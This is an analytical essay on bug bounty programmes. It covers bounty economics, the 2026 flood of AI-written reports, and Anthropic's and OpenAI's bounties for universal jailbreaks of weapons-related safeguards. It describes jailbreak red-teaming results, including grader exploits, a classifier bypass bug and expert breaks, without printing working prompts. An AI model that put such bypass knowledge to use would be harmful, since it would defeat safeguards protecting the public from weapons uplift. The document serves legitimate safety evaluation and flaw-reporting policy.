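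Bounties seem to depend on attracting new people. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of flaws found rose in proportion to h^1.10, where h is the number of participants, so a programme with twice as many participants would have about 2.1 times as many findings. Each participant found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. The researchers think this is because people bring different skills and ways of thinking, and soon run out of flaws that their own approach can reveal.

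Participants also have a financial reason to move on. In the HackerOne data, total earnings from one programme grew with the number of findings k in proportion to k^1.40, but the chance of reaching k findings fell in proportion to k^−1.85. The expected payoff therefore changed as

k^1.40 × k^−1.85 = k^−0.45

which means that it fell as a participant went further into the same programme. Discoveries fell too, roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. By week 16 a typical programme was getting about a third as many valid findings as in its first week. Every new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

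Maillart and colleagues recommend that vendors put more effort into recruiting newcomers than into keeping their best participants, and that they direct people to parts of the product that have just changed. The data don't prove that recruitment causes discoveries, because a product with many flaws may attract more people. The researchers also had no record of how many hours each participant worked. When reports to a programme dwindle, the product may have few flaws left, or the participants may have gone elsewhere.

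### AI-written reports and AI-found flaws

Since 2025, AI has made it much easier to write a bounty report, whether or not there is a flaw to report. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bounty at the start of February 2026. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* quotes curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, who complained of an "explosion in AI slop reports" that took a lot of time to disprove. Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, received more than four times as many submissions over three weeks in March, most of them false or of low quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.

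False reports are expensive because someone has to read them. If triage takes t minutes per report and a share v of reports are valid, the vendor spends

t / v

minutes of triage for every real flaw. Chrome's staff used to need 5 to 30 minutes or more per report. At 30 minutes, a programme in which 15% of reports are valid spends 200 minutes per flaw, and one in which 5% are valid spends ten hours.

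The quality of reports to curl then recovered within weeks. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. He thought that almost every report now involved AI, but 15 to 16% identified a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. Better tools probably explain much of the change, though ending the bounty may also have deterred people who submitted anything a chatbot produced.

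The developers now had too many real flaws to deal with. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024, or more than one a day, and that his wife was worried about his working hours. Stenberg had expected curl to publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. He also warned that attackers could find the same flaws with the same tools before the developers could fix them.

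The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded programme that paid for reports of flaws in open-source software, stopped paying for new findings for the same reason. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports HackerOne's explanation that flaws were being found faster than open-source projects could fix them. Node.js, a volunteer project that makes software for running web applications, had relied on this money for its rewards and could no longer offer them, though it still accepts reports.

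Large companies have changed what they will pay for. By March 2026, Google had received more Chrome bug reports that year than in all of 2025. It refocused the bounty on flaws that its own AI tools were missing and automated much of its triage. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek reports that some individual rewards may fall, but that Google still expected its total payout to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million.

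In March, Google complained about reports of bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In August, Apple limited the number of reports a participant could have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). By early October, Google had closed part of its bounty for open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the decision to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports. These limits save reviewers' time, but they can also delay or shut out a report of a serious flaw.

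An advantage of a jailbreak bounty is that the vendor can automatically run a submitted prompt several times and reject it if it never works, before anyone reads the report. The vendor still needs a reliable way to decide whether the replies are harmful, which proved hard in Anthropic's first large bounty.

### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic used a bounty to test its constitutional classifiers, AI models that screen the prompts sent to a chatbot and its replies. It trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. Anthropic offered the bounty for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Someone without expertise would need many such answers to make a chemical or biological weapon, so Anthropic considers a universal jailbreak much more dangerous than a trick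 that works once.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which Anthropic ran through HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Their task was to get answers to ten questions, and each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered. An answer counted if an AI grader found that it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards.

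The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine reports got answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report got more than five answers, and no participant got more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about how long people had worked.

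Anthropic made the task easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker. It told participants how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could learn which answers had passed and try again. But the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it in that form. Strong results for such a system are weak evidence of how a version that customers would accept would perform.

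The bounty also exposed weaknesses outside the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak worked because a software mistake let through a short stretch of text after a classifier had flagged it. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grader, and Sharma and colleagues think many of the answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. A fixed test suite might have missed both problems, because its author would have had to anticipate them.

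In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version for a week. According to the company, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four got the system to answer all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Participants in the earlier round had spent more hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but they were a different group attacking a different version with different questions.

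Later rounds, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report, produced more universal jailbreaks. The researchers counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Prompts sent by participants | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that got all eight answers |
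|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | Four at half detail, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier, which judges each reply together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | One at half detail, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version, in which a cheap classifier decides what the better one checks | 569,000 | 5 | None at similar detail to an unguarded model |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per prompt as the previous generation. This could be luck, because participants found only two. At the previous generation's rate, they would have been expected to find about four in 226,000 prompts, with about a 20% chance of finding two or fewer. The time to the first universal jailbreak also suggests an improvement, but it comes from a single success. The two-stage version is harder to compare because Anthropic changed the questions and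 the payments, and reported universal jailbreaks against a different standard of detail.

In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Someone who knew only the bounty's result would have thought the system stronger than it was.

The final version combined the two-stage design with a check on the model's internal signals. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which made it practical to use, unlike the system in the first bounty. Participants attacked it for more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak that gave answers comparable to an unguarded model's.

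### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a similar series of bounties since July 2025, when it announced the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI repeated the challenge for its next main model in the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts.

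The next model's bounty had a narrower scope. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) let participants attack GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex. A jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT, where far more people would probably try one, would not have qualified. The challenge was easier in one way, because it had five questions instead of ten.

In July 2026, OpenAI turned the series into a continuing private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) invites applications on a rolling basis, and accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. A continuing programme is an improvement because a vendor may change a model or its safeguards at any time. But OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won an earlier prize, how many people had tried or how long they had spent. Anthropic's reports give all three for at least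 some of its rounds.

OpenAI has good reason not to publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, but it could publish the number of participants, hours and successful reports without helping an attacker.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

The rule of three can be applied to hours as well as to attacks. If participants work for T hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and the chance of finding one is the same in every hour, then with 95% confidence the rate of discovery is below

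3 / T

per hour. After the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first bounty, the rate could still have been as high as one per 1,570 hours. After 1,700 hours on the final version, it could be as high as one per 570. Ten people working full time would put in that many hours in about a week and a half, so the result doesn't rule out that a small, determined group would soon succeed.

The calculation also depends on attackers being no better than the participants, but the experts who broke the two-stage version were better. Adaptive attackers learn from their failures, so someone's hundredth hour may be more productive than their first.

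If the vendor doesn't know the number of hours, an unclaimed prize means even less. People take part only if they expect it to be worth their time:

q × R > c

where q is a participant's chance of winning, R is the reward and c is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a skilled researcher expects a universal jailbreak to take 100 hours, values each hour at $100 and sees a 25% chance of finding one before anyone else. The attempt would cost $10,000. A prize of $25,000 has an expected value of $6,250, so the researcher would stay away, but would take part for $50,000. Reputation and curiosity also attract people, so some will try when the money alone isn't enough.

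A vendor could use this reasoning to learn more from a bounty. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by the researcher Andy Ozment to start with a low reward R₀ and raise it by a fixed amount ε for each unit of time until someone claims it:

R(t) = R₀ + ε × t

Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so anyone who waits for a higher reward risks getting nothing. If many capable people know about the offer, the amount at which someone claims it roughly measures how hard the product is to break. A prize still unclaimed at $500,000 would be much better evidence of safety than one still unclaimed at $25,000.

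A participant who finds a jailbreak may also have reasons not to claim the prize. A criminal could use it or sell it, and a researcher might prefer publishing it to signing a non-disclosure agreement. Someone who expects a bigger prize for the next model could wait and see whether the jailbreak still works on it. Maillart and colleagues suggest that vendors make payment quick and predictable so that the black market tempts fewer people.

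Participants may also stop too early. Anthropic's first bounty paid the same for an answer with half the detail an unguarded model would give as for one with full detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks if the company had paid more for them.

Buyers may never learn of a failure even when someone reports it, because the vendor may reject it as out of scope, or pay a partial reward at its discretion and publish nothing. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for the number of active participants, the hours they spent, the size of the reward, and all reports that showed harmful behaviour, including those the vendor didn't pay for. A platform or an outside evaluator could confirm the figures, since the vendor has a reason to classify awkward findings as out of scope.

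### Legal protection and shared reports

People who look for AI failures outside a bounty risk losing their accounts or being sued. In July 2023, many leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none gave outside research comprehensive protection. Their terms of service often prohibited it, and some researchers who reported flaws had their accounts suspended. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for better protection in an open letter in March 2024.

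Ordinary security research is much safer, because many companies promise not to take action against researchers who follow their rules, and the US Justice Department has safeguards for good-faith work. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly cover tests for problems such as discrimination and harmful output, which may not count as security flaws.

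Researchers also lack an obvious place to report what they find. Longpre (2025) said in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that people who discover an AI flaw tend to keep it to themselves, email one company or post it on social media. If they tell only one company, others may remain exposed, because a jailbreak for one model often works on competing models.

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, present proposals that they developed with colleagues from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and HackerOne:

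- Researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. For harmful output, they would also give figures on how often it appears.
- Developers would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for testing.
- Bounties would cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.
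- A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needs to act on it, such as model developers, app makers and government agencies. It would tell the public after a delay, and would set the length of the delay for sensitive flaws.

The standard report would help with triage, and the figures would make it harder to present a one-in-a-thousand accident as a serious weakness. The safe harbour offers less protection if the company writes the testing rules, because it could exclude the research it least wants. Common rules written by someone other than the vendor would deal with this problem. A promise not to sue also wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account, but an appeal to an outside body would help.

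Developers have some reasonable objections. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad pointed out at the workshop that nobody had a clear way to tell which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in which fields. A company's monitoring system can't distinguish a researcher trying to get instructions for a weapon from a criminal doing the same, and a criminal who gets caught could claim to be a researcher. Vetting participants in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for their private bounties, reduces this risk but excludes people the company doesn't know or doesn't like. A compromise would be to protect anyone who tests for less dangerous failures, and have an independent body vet those who want to test whether a model gives instructions for weapons.

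A coordination centre would also hold a valuable collection of working attacks. If it sent a jailbreak to every company that might be affected, the jailbreak would be more likely to leak before they had all fixed their models. The centre could reduce this risk by sending most recipients only a description at first.

Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. Google started a separate bounty for its AI products in 2025 and clarified the rules on scope and rewards, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. OpenAI now has a bounty for safety problems alongside its security and biology programmes. For open-source software, Google helped found Akrites, a project that collects vulnerability reports centrally to reduce the burden on the developers who fix the flaws. A similar centre for AI would need enough staff and automated triage to handle the volume of reports that curl and Google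 have seen in 2026.
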